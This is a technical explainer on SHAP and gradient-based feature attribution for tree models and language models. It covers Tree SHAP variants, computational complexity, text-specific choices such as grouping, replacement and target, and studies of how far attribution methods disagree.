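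Lundberg and colleagues presented the path-dependent rule as an estimate of the conditional expectation. More training data would not make the two match, because the figures in the table already assume unlimited data in the same proportions. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this mismatch the "path dependency problem" and traces it to an implicit assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the others. If the features are independent, all four rows agree.

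This tree's counts aren't enough to compute the marginal values either, because they don't show how many of the 50 rows in the x₁ = 0 leaf have x₂ = 1.

A user reported a related failure in the GitHub discussion thread *TreeSHAP is not exact*. Tree SHAP gave two features unequal values, even though swapping them changed nothing in the user's dataset or one-tree model. The features in the AND model are also interchangeable if 40 rows are (1, 1) and each of the other three combinations has 20 rows, but Tree SHAP assigns 0.333 to x₁ and 0.267 to x₂ when the tree splits on x₁ first.

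### How much the shape of the tree matters

The background version is implementation invariant, meaning that two trees that always return the same output get the same attributions. The path-dependent version can give them different attributions. A defender of that version could reply that training produces only one of the trees. In the first AND example, a standard training algorithm would split on x₁ first, because that leaves much less variance in the output (0.08, against 0.17 for a first split on x₂).

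Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, answer this with a case in which the choice is almost a tie. Their function returns 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, it returns 1 when x₁ is negative and 2 when x₁ is positive. Splitting on x₂ first leaves a variance of 0.160, and splitting on x₁ first leaves 0.158, so a slightly different training sample could reverse the choice. These are the attributions for an input with negative x₁ and positive x₂, calculated from their parameters:

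| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₂ split first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, x₁ split first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Which feature has the larger effect depends on the tree, and 27% of the data lies in this region. That could matter in lending, where US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. Two lenders with identical scoring functions could give the same applicant different reasons. But the example was built to show the problem, so it doesn't show how often the top feature would change in practice.

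Tree SHAP was a response to an older method, by Saabas, whose credits depend on the order of splits. Saabas's method follows the input down the tree and credits each split's feature with the resulting change in the average output. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a risk score is 80 for people with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, a tree that splits on fever first gives someone with both symptoms +20 for fever and +40 for cough. If the model is changed so that cough adds 10 points to the score, and cough moves to the top of the tree, its credit falls to +25 although it now matters more, whereas Tree SHAP raises cough's credit from 30 to 35.

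Tree SHAP succeeds here because it averages over the orders in which features join, and because the features in this example are independent. When features are correlated, its path-dependent value function makes the attributions depend partly on split order again. The consistency guarantee also concerns contributions under the chosen value function, so it does not apply when rearranging the tree changes that function.

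### The defence, and the current default

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) concede in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that path-dependent values can differ between equivalent trees, but say that efficient computation has made this version the most widely used in practice. Another advantage is that an analyst can compute the values from the model without having the data. The counts they use come from the whole training set instead of a few hundred rows, and a feature that no tree splits on always gets zero, which conditional values don't guarantee.

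Ensembles may also reduce the problem. A forest with equal numbers of the two AND trees would give x₁ and x₂ attributions of 0.407 and 0.193, halfway between the marginal and conditional values. But training algorithms tend to put the strongest features near the top of many trees, so the differences may not cancel out. The path-dependent version is reasonable for a quick look at a model, but the background version is easier to defend when someone will act on the explanation, because one can explain its value function without describing the tree.

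Some trees avoid the background version's main computational burden. The CatBoost library builds trees that apply the same split across each level, so the leaves form a complete grid and their counts give the number of training rows in each cell. Filom and colleagues use these counts to compute marginal values based on the entire training set, without a separate background sample. Their method calculates the values for every leaf once and stores them in a table, so explaining a prediction mostly requires looking them up.

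Since version 0.47, SHAP's software has by default run the background version if the user passes background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Its documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows. For the AND model, passing the 100 training rows therefore gives 0.400 and 0.200, while passing only the model gives 0.450 and 0.150. The documentation still described this default in June 2026, shortly after the release of version 0.52.0 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). The shapiq library, which also computes interactions, uses the path-dependent version by default.

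### Faster algorithms

Most work on speeding up Tree SHAP has focused on the path-dependent version. Fast TreeSHAP and Woodelf reduce the D² in its running time to D, but according to Wettenstein and colleagues, they first need a preparation step that grows exponentially with depth, which makes them impractical for deep trees.

Linear TreeShap, which Peng Yu and colleagues published in 2022, also removes one factor of D. It treats the numbers stored for each coalition size as the coefficients of a polynomial and works with the polynomial's values at a few points. In *QuadraSHAP*'s (2026) benchmark on five text-classification datasets, Tree SHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per prediction and Linear TreeShap took 7 to 87, making it 4 to 20 times faster.

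Rounding errors can make Linear TreeShap's results badly wrong on large trees. *QuadraSHAP* measured how far the attributions were from summing to the required total. The gap was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 10 leaves, but about 10 with 10,000 leaves and 700 with 100,000. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes an earlier version of the algorithm as even less stable.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoids this problem by writing the Shapley value as an integral. Let each of the other features be present with probability p, find the average change when the feature of interest joins, and average that over all p from 0 to 1. For x₁ in the AND tree that splits on x₁ first, this gives

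φ₁ = ∫₀¹ (1 − 0.5) × [p + 0.8(1 − p)] dp = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

which matches the earlier result. For any tree, the function inside the integral is a polynomial in p, so a weighted sum of its values at a few fixed points gives the integral exactly. Eight points are enough for paths with up to 16 different features. For longer paths, Wettenstein and colleagues found that the error with eight points was still no larger than ordinary rounding error.

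They timed the method against XGBoost's implementation of Tree SHAP on 12 models. These are the times in seconds for explaining 1,000 predictions on an ordinary processor with four of them:

| Dataset | Trees | Greatest depth | Tree SHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,000 | 16 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| California housing | 1,000 | 16 | 29.0 | 7.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 16 | 51.8 | 5.6 |
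| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 52 | 8.3 | 0.8 |

Across all 12 models, the speed-up ranged from 1.06 to 10.6 times, with a median of 3.8. For interactions between pairs of features, it ranged from 3.8 to 58 times. On a graphics processor, the new method was faster for single features on every model that could be compared, but slower for pairs on 3 of 11 models. Tree SHAP became numerically unstable beyond a tree depth of 32, while the new method did not.

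XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version of the faster algorithm for the release after 3.2.0. The SHAP library uses XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so its users will get it too. The new algorithm's values are still path-dependent and still vary with the order of the splits.

### Which other models allow exact values

Computer scientists have also asked which models could have a fast algorithm like Tree SHAP. When features are independent, these are the models whose average output can be computed quickly. Shapley values sum to the prediction minus this average, so a fast algorithm for the Shapley values also gives the average. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2022) proved that, with independent features, a fast way to compute the average also yields a fast way to compute the Shapley values.

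The average is easy to compute for a tree by multiplying each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it and adding the results. Computing it is #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing exact SHAP values on a class of logical circuits that includes yes/no decision trees. In these circuits, the parts joined by an AND must share no features, and the parts joined by an OR must never be true together. A tree meets the second condition because no input can reach two leaves. If either condition is dropped, the problem becomes computationally hard.

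Conditional values are much harder to compute when features depend on each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them can be #P-hard even for a single-split tree that returns one of its features. The problem is also #P-hard when the distribution is given by the rows of a table, although the background version of Tree SHAP computes marginal values from the same rows in O(TRL). If the path-dependent algorithm returned conditional values for every tree and distribution, it would solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

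Marzouk and colleagues extended the positive results in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025). They gave polynomial-time algorithms for computing baseline and marginal Shapley values for several kinds of model, including decision trees. These algorithms assume that the data follow a hidden Markov model, which allows dependence along a sequence of features. They also proved hardness results for many neural networks and for tree ensembles that classify by voting. Additivity doesn't help with these ensembles because their output is the winner of a vote rather than the sum of the trees' outputs.

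*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for other models with a convenient structure, including linear models, Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks. For a model without such a structure, an analyst can train a tree ensemble to imitate it and run Tree SHAP on the ensemble. The values are then exact only for the ensemble, so before relying on them the analyst should check how closely the two models agree, both on real inputs and on the hybrid inputs that the marginal value function uses.

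## Applying SHAP and gradients to text

Before applying SHAP or a gradient method to text, an analyst has to decide what counts as one feature, since text has no fixed columns as a table does. The analyst also has to decide what the text looks like without that feature and which number from the model to explain. Gradient methods give each token one score for every number in its embedding, often thousands, so the analyst must also choose how to combine these into a single score per token. Different choices can produce conflicting attributions even from the same method, so they are worth checking first when SHAP and gradients conflict on a text.

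### "Not bad"

Suppose a sentiment model gives the phrase "not bad" a score of +1, where positive scores mean approval. It gives −0.5 to "not" alone, −2 to "bad" alone and 0 to an empty text. Here are three ways to score the two words:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each word to an empty text | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Remove each word from the phrase | +3 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Shapley values | +1.25 | −0.25 | +1 |

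Each Shapley value is the average of the two numbers above it. As with fever and cough, a word's Shapley value differs from the effect of removing the word. "Bad" gets −0.25, but deleting it would lower the score from +1 to −0.5. The two words together score 3.5 more than the sum of their separate scores, and each word gets half of this difference.

### Words, phrases and Owen values

One word may consist of several tokens, but most readers want scores for words or phrases. With Integrated Gradients, an analyst can add up the tokens' scores. The integration path does not depend on how the analyst groups the tokens, so a phrase always gets the same total.

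Shapley values do depend on how words are grouped. Suppose the example becomes "not bad at all", where "at all" is one unit that adds 1.2 to the score if "not" and "bad" are both present, and nothing otherwise. "At all" then contributes only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.4. "Not" gets 1.65 and "bad" gets 0.15, a total of 1.8. If the analyst treats "not bad" as a single unit, that unit gets 1.6 and "at all" gets 0.6.

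For text, the SHAP library defaults to its partition explainer, which arranges the tokens in a hierarchy of groups and computes Owen values instead of ordinary Shapley values. Guillermo Owen proposed Owen values in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups. An Owen value averages a player's contribution only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. If "not" and "bad" form a group, "at all" can't join between them, which leaves four of the six orders.

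| Grouping | "not" | "bad" | "at all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | 1.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| "Not" and "bad" together | 1.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| "Bad" and "at all" together | 1.85 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the scores for "not" and "bad" add up to 1.6, the same score "not bad" gets as a single unit. Owen values guarantee this for the groups in the hierarchy, so the scores stay consistent when a reader moves from words to phrases. However, Owen values don't fully satisfy the symmetry axiom. If a text scores 1 only when three particular words are all present, the words are interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them are grouped together, those two have Owen values of 1/4 each, while the third has 1/2.

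The hierarchy also makes the calculation feasible. Suppose the hierarchy repeatedly splits a text of 128 words in half. When the explainer scores one word, it groups the other 127 into seven blocks, of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 words, and each block is either wholly present or wholly absent. That gives 2⁷ = 128 coalitions for each word and about 11,000 for the whole text, compared with 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the Shapley formula. With long inputs, the explainer may stop splitting before it reaches single tokens. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as dividing the text into spans and giving every token in a span the same score.

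### Taking a word out

Deleting a word is the simplest way to make it absent, but this shifts the words after it forward, and the remaining text may be ungrammatical or mean something else. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the other words in place. This suits models such as BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, but most chat models were trained without mask tokens. Padding tokens, normally used to bring short texts up to a common length, also keep the other words in place, but software often makes the model ignore them.

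Another option is to have a second model fill the gap. This resembles the conditional value function, since the replacement fits the remaining words, and it shares that function's weakness. If the second model completes "The food was not ..." with "bad", it restores the word that was removed, and "bad" seems to have no effect.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) wrote the replacements by hand to explain why FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives a sentence about strong quarterly earnings a sentiment score of 0.94. For their neutral version, they deleted "strong" and replaced "earnings" with "financial statement". The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong" and 0.05 for "earnings". When they replaced "strong" with "stable" instead of deleting it, the values became 0.57 and 0.34.

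The choice of replacement can change the sign of a word's Shapley value. In the "not bad" example, suppose a missing "not" is replaced by "very" and a missing "bad" by "good", and the model gives +3 to "very good", −2 to "not good" and −3 to "very bad". The Shapley value of "not" falls from +1.25 to −0.5, and "bad" has a value of −1.5. These values account for the drop in the model's output from "very good" to "not bad", whereas the earlier ones compared "not bad" with an empty text.

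Integrated Gradients weakens words gradually instead of deleting them, usually by scaling their embeddings down to an all-zero baseline. If the score were multilinear in the two words' strengths (−0.5 × not − 2 × bad + 3.5 × not × bad), it would also return +1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", but real networks are not multilinear in their embeddings. Chen and Guo avoid Integrated Gradients on text because embeddings may not preserve relationships between words, such as "strong" being more favourable than "stable". They use hand-written replacements, which let them prove that if "strong" scores at least as high as "stable" in every version of the sentence, its Shapley value is at least as high too.

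### Which number to explain

Analysts can explain a single next token's logit, probability or log-probability. Suppose removing a word lowers the logit of every possible next token by 2. The word gets credit for 2 points of the chosen token's logit but none for the token's probability, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested how much Integrated Gradients attributions depend on whether the target is the logit, log-probability or probability. The test compared how the three targets rank the prompt's tokens when explaining short answers by the language model OLMoE-1B-7B to 120 factual questions. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability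 and probability.

The last figure is possible, even though a higher probability always means a higher log-probability, because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which the probability changes. At any one point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so points where the probability is high count for more when it is the target. Gradient×Input uses the gradient at a single point, so it would rank the tokens identically for both targets.

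Explaining a whole answer also requires a target. One choice is the probability the model assigns to the original answer when parts of the prompt are missing. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and Shapley values are additive, so an analyst can explain each token separately and add up the results. This does not work for plain probabilities, because they multiply.

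Some commercial models return only text, in which case the analyst can generate a new answer for each coalition and measure its similarity to the original. Even services that return probabilities may do so only for the few most likely tokens, which may no longer include the original answer once half the prompt is removed.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared attributions for the log-probability of an answer with attributions for five text-based measures. When they explained news summaries with their version of LIME, the text-based attributions had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the log-probability attributions. Attributions for two of the similarity measures had a correlation of 0.91 with each other. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought a similarity-based explanation better described how the model had produced its summary, and 35% chose the one based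 on log-probability. The researchers acknowledge that the survey measures how people perceive explanations, and that participants could not see what the model had actually used.

### From an embedding gradient to one score

Multiplying an embedding by its gradient, or applying Integrated Gradients to it, gives one product for every number in the embedding. The usual ways to combine these are to add them up or to take their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose each embedding has only four numbers:

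| Word | Products | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| "bad" | 0.6, −0.5, 0.3, −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.03 |

The two sums add up to 1, the model's score for the phrase, so they preserve completeness. They also keep the sign and are close to the Shapley values of +1.25 and −0.25. The norms are never negative, and they rank "bad" first because its large products no longer cancel. Norms can be useful for finding tokens to which the model responds strongly in any direction. But comparing them with Shapley values here would make gradients and SHAP appear to disagree about the most important word, when the disagreement comes entirely from taking norms instead of sums in the last step.

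### When the output is also an input

A chat model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. In Nguyen's example, a user asks for a French translation of "The dog is black" and the model answers "Le chien est noir". "Le chien est" helps the model predict that an adjective comes next, while "black" determines which one. Whether "Le chien est" should get credit for "noir" depends on what the user wants to know.

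Nguyen proposes that every attribution come with a "contract" that states the score it explains, what stays fixed, which output is being explained, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. In his test on OLMoE, with the logit as the target, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, measured by absolute value, and the question received 25%. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to the markers that structure a chat, and much of that went to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no content.

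Suppose a model's summary contains a fact that is not in the source document. An analyst finds that the preceding words of the summary have the highest scores, and concludes that the document did not contribute to the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores show what helped the model predict the next word, but a passage in the document may still have misled the model. To find that passage, the analyst should hold the earlier words of the summary fixed and assign scores only to the document. When Nguyen did the equivalent for his questions, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed. Its correlation with the earlier ranking was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same.

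SHAP users face the same decision, since they can either treat earlier answer tokens as features or keep them present in every coalition. Keeping them present has its own drawback, because it can hide the indirect effects of input words. The model writes "noir" rather than "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and it writes "chien" because of "dog". With "chien" fixed, "dog" may get no credit for the masculine form. Explaining the log-probability of the whole answer captures the effect of "dog" on "chien", but it doesn't show which part of the answer each input word influenced.

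### When the answer is random

TokenSHAP, a 2024 adaptation of SHAP, deletes random sets of tokens from a prompt, requests a new answer each time and compares it with the original answer. According to *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), it measures similarity with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. A token's score is the average similarity with the token present minus the average with it absent. Most chat systems choose tokens partly at random, so the answer can also change when no tokens are deleted.

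TF-IDF is a crude measure, because "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" share most of their words but give opposite instructions. If every set is equally likely to be drawn, the difference in averages does not estimate the Shapley value, which gives every size of set the same total weight. For "at all" in "not bad at all", the difference would be 0.3 instead of the Shapley value of 0.4.

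Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which of Shapley's axioms survive random answers. The last column below gives the number of model calls for a prompt with ten features, calculated from their formulas:

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer at every use | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley values, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
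| Sliding window of three features | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Remove one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Completeness fails in the first row because the calculation uses the same coalition more than once, and the model can return a different value each time. In the "not bad" game, v for "bad" alone has a plus sign in the score of "bad" and a minus sign in the score of "not". If the model returns −2 on one call and −1.6 on another, the two terms don't cancel, and the scores can sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Storing the first value for each coalition and reusing it fixes this and saves model calls.

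The sliding window computes Shapley values for three neighbouring features while all the others stay present, then moves along by one feature and averages the results. Naudot and colleagues use a game with four features and a window of two to show that this method violates completeness and symmetry, but they calculate its values as if the features outside the window were absent. They give 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, but the correct values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Their conclusion still holds, because the correct values sum to 3.25 instead of 2, and two interchangeable features still receive different values.

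The "yes" for null players means that a feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if the sampled outputs are the same with and without it in every coalition. If the model ignores a word but the similarity of its answers varies at random between 0.7 and 0.8, the answers with and without the word will differ by chance, and the word will usually get a nonzero score. Storing answers makes the scores add up exactly for one random draw of the game, but it doesn't prevent this error, because the coalitions with and without the word have separate stored answers. Averaging many answers for each coalition reduces the noise but requires proportionally more model calls.

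A different approach measures the noise and compares each word's effect with it. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample many answers to the original prompt and record how similar they are to one another. They then replace one token with a close neighbour in embedding space, sample again, and test whether the new answers differ from the originals more than the originals differ among themselves. This gives each token a score and a p-value, so readers can tell a real effect from chance. These scores are not Shapley values because, like gradients, they measure the response to a small change. If "awful" replaces "bad" and the answer stays negative, "bad" gets a low score although the answer depends on it.

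### Long documents

For long documents, Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed MExGen, which first scores whole sentences or paragraphs by dropping units from the text. It then splits the top few into phrases or words and scores the resulting mixture of long and short units. One of its scoring methods, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that drops no more than two or three units at a time. Another, L-SHAP, averages a unit's effect over coalitions in which only its near neighbours may be absent.

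Suppose an article has 20 sentences of five phrases each. With ten samples per unit, C-LIME would need 1,000 model runs to score all 100 phrases. Scoring only the sentences first takes 200 runs. If the analyst then splits the top three into phrases, scoring the resulting 17 sentences and 15 phrases takes another 320, for a total of 520. The saving grows with the length of the document.

The shortcut can miss important phrases. If one phrase in a sentence strongly supports the answer and another opposes it equally strongly, the sentence scores near zero and isn't split. MExGen also selects the highest scores rather than the largest absolute values, so it doesn't split a sentence that strongly opposes the answer.

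Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with the SHAP library's partition explainer, giving the latter at least as many model runs. They gradually removed the highest-scoring text and measured how far the output moved from the original. All three versions of MExGen did better than the partition explainer on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On one set of news summaries, L-SHAP scored 13.8, removing one unit at a time scored 13.1, and the partition explainer scored 9.4. The test removes text, which is also how MExGen computes its scores. The small gap between L-SHAP and removing one unit at a time suggests that much of the benefit came from the choice of units.

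Exact Shapley values are practical to compute when a text is divided into few enough units. Chen and Guo asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and treated the text under each risk heading as one feature. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 has six headings and therefore 64 coalitions, and computing its values took about 9.7 seconds. The Wells Fargo report has seven headings and 128 coalitions, and the computation took about 13.3 seconds. That is 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per coalition, which is very little for a model reading up to 20 pages, so the requests probably ran in parallel or shared some of the work.

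The results are less convincing than the speed. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Chen and Guo say that the Shapley values captured the main causes, but "Credit Risks" got more points (4.04) than "Market and Liquidity Risks" (2.75). Both banks received the maximum overall score of 10, so the rating did not separate the bank that failed from the one that survived. The narrow confidence intervals (3.92 to 4.15 for credit risks) come from repeating the calculation 30 times, so they measure how consistent GPT-5.2 is, not how accurate.

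Vitale and colleagues use a similar strategy for prompts that ask a model to write or summarise code. Their method, FeatureSHAP, divides a prompt into parts such as the task description and individual requirements. They report that it explains an answer within seconds and requires much less computation than scoring every token. A programmer can also act on a score for "ignore upper and lower case" more easily than on separate scores for its words.

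Replacing the language model with a simpler predictor can also make exact Shapley values practical to compute. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to TokenSHAP, finds the places in a document where the preceding words most resemble the answer so far, then predicts the next word by a vote among the tokens that follow those places. It computes exact Shapley values for this vote in polynomial time, but the language model may have arrived at its word differently. Under the paper's formula, a token in the document can get a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. This helps find where a number or name came from, but "not bad" would get no credit for the answer "positive".

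### Looking for a few interactions

The "not bad at all" game has eight coalitions, but four numbers describe it completely: −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad", 3.5 for that pair and 1.2 for all three units together. SPEX, a method from 2025, assumes that in long texts, too, only a small share of the possible interactions has much effect on the output. It chooses coalitions so that a sparse Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing, can identify the important interactions without testing every possible one.

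This suits language, in which negations and idioms depend on particular combinations of words. An analyst can also report the interactions, so readers would see that "not" and "bad" reverse each other. But the assumption can fail when an answer depends on many weak combinations spread over a long document, because a short list of interactions will leave out part of what determined the answer.

### What each side costs

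Gradient methods require access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients, but some language models may need more.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. As the embeddings grow from zero to their actual values, the router switches between subnetworks and the output jumps, but gradients don't capture these jumps. Nguyen measured how far the attributions were from summing to the required total. The median gap was 56% of the total with 20 points along this path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding points did not reliably help. When he made the router keep the subnetworks it had chosen for the actual text, the gap fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. However, the attributions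 then describe a slightly altered model, which gives the same output for the actual text but perhaps not for the baseline. In a different kind of language model, which fills in masked text over several rounds, a gap of 13% remained with 2,048 points.

The table gives the cost of explaining one number for a text with 100 units:

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient×Input or AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward |
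| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 of each, sometimes over 2,000 |
| Remove one unit at a time | 101 |
| Sliding window of three units | 784 |
| C-LIME, ten samples per unit | 1,000 |
| Owen values, balanced hierarchy | about 6,700 |
| Sampled Shapley values, 1,000 draws per unit | 200,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The figures for the last six methods assume one pass per coalition. This is true if the target is the log-probability of a fixed answer, because the model can score all the answer's tokens in a single pass. If the target is similarity between answers, the model has to generate a new answer for every coalition, which takes roughly one pass per token. For 50-token answers, the 6,700 coalitions used for the Owen values would take about 335,000 passes.

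## How far the two disagree on language models, and which one tracks the model

SHAP usually needs far more passes through a language model than gradient methods do. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the methods give different answers and SHAP's is closer to what the model does. Researchers have often measured how much the attributions differ, but testing which one is right is harder, because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real language model and the usual substitutes for it are biased toward some methods.

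### Measuring agreement

Attribution methods report scores on different scales, so most studies compare rankings. Kendall's τ is the number of word pairs that two attributions rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. At τ = 0.5, the attributions order 75% of pairs the same way. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is usually larger than τ for the same two rankings, so a ρ of 0.6 in one study may mean no more agreement than a τ of 0.4 in another.

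Two methods can agree about the words that matter and still have a low rank correlation. Suppose only two of a review's 20 words affect the model much. Both methods rank those two words at the top, in the same order, but order the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs, the 37 that include an important word always agree, and the other 153 are as likely to agree as disagree, so τ averages only 0.19.

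Two methods can also correlate highly and still disagree about which word matters most. If their rankings of 20 words are the same except that the first word in one is tenth in the other, τ is still 0.91.

Top-k overlap avoids the first problem by comparing only each method's k highest-scoring words and reporting the share in common. But the overlap expected by chance depends on the length of the text. Two random sets of five words share 25% of their members on average in a 20-word text and 5% in a 100-word text. Top-k overlap also ignores the order and sign of the scores.

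Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between explanations, and used the answers to build six measures of it. Suppose two methods both give "not", "bad", "ending" and "plot" as the top four words of a review. The first ranks them in that order and gives only "bad" a negative score. The second swaps "ending" and "plot" and gives all four words positive scores.

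| Measure | What has to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The word | 100% |
| Sign agreement | The word and its sign | 75% |
| Rank agreement | The word and its position | 50% |
| Signed rank agreement | The word, its sign and its position | 25% |

The other two measures apply to any features the user cares about. For these four words, Spearman's ρ is 0.8, and the methods rank 83% of the word pairs in the same order.

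Of the 25 data scientists, 21 had often run into disagreements, and 24 thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable. In a second study, 86% of participants settled such disagreements with ad hoc rules or were unsure how to settle them.

### The comparisons of 2022

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared five attribution methods and attention weights on DistilBERT. They used two datasets of film reviews and three datasets of sentence pairs, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same. For each dataset, they explained 500 predictions by each of three separately trained copies of the model. These are the average values of Kendall's τ for four pairs of methods:

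| Dataset | Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP | Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP | Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| MNLI | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Quora | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| SNLI | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 |

Each of the two methods named after SHAP agrees much more with the gradient method it is based on than with the other SHAP method. On SST-2, the two SHAP methods rank only 52% of word pairs in the same order, barely better than chance. Researchers who report how well "SHAP" agrees with gradients therefore have to specify which algorithm they used.

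Both SHAP methods in the table use backpropagation. LIME was the only method in the study that masked words, and its τ with Integrated Gradients ranged from about 0.1 to 0.29. This is the study's closest evidence on how far explanations based on removing words differ from those based on gradients, although LIME's regression weights differ from Kernel SHAP's.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from estimation error. With a single shared baseline, Gradient SHAP converges to Integrated Gradients as the number of draws grows. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one. If they used it for both methods, their rankings should have converged, but the two methods ordered only 70% to 77% of pairs the same way.

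Agreement was much higher on the study's other model, an LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time. This is possibly because the LSTM had a single layer, while DistilBERT has several layers in which words interact. The methods give the same answer for a linear model, so they should agree more closely on a simpler network. Krishna and colleagues also found frequent disagreement among six methods, including Kernel SHAP and LIME. However, their text model was an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic, so their results may not carry over to transformers.

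Critics had often argued that attention weights do not explain a model because they correlate poorly with established attributions. Neely and colleagues answer that the established attributions also correlate poorly with one another, so none of them can serve as the standard. They recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation and instead have people check whether explanations fit their intuition. The first recommendation follows from the results, but the second is weaker because an explanation can fit human intuition without matching the model.

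### Removing the words with the highest scores

A more direct test of an attribution changes the text and measures how much the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the highest-scoring words, so a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words, so a smaller drop is better. Neither measure needs an agreed correct attribution, and most comparisons on language models use these two or something similar.

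But the result depends on how many words the tester removes. Suppose a sentiment model gives a review 1 point if it contains "great" or "superb" or both, and another 0.4 points for "catchy". A review with all three words scores 1.4. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, assigns 0 to both "great" and "superb", because the review keeps the full point as long as one of them remains. It assigns 0.4 to "catchy". The Shapley values are 0.5 each for "great" and "superb" and 0.4 for "catchy".

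| Test | Ranking by occlusion | Ranking by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing the top word | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fall after removing the top two words | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Score with only the top word kept | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Occlusion is guaranteed to do at least as well as Shapley values on the first test, because it ranks words by the quantity that test measures. Shapley values do better on the other two. The model and both sets of attributions are the same in all three tests, so a tester could choose the winner by choosing how many words to remove.

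Comprehensiveness is v of the full text minus v of the text without the top words. Sufficiency uses v of the top words alone. A removal-based method computes its attributions from values of the same game, provided that the test and the method replace missing words in the same way. A gradient method uses none of these values. Testing by masking words therefore favors SHAP, just as testing with very small changes to the embeddings would favor the plain gradient.

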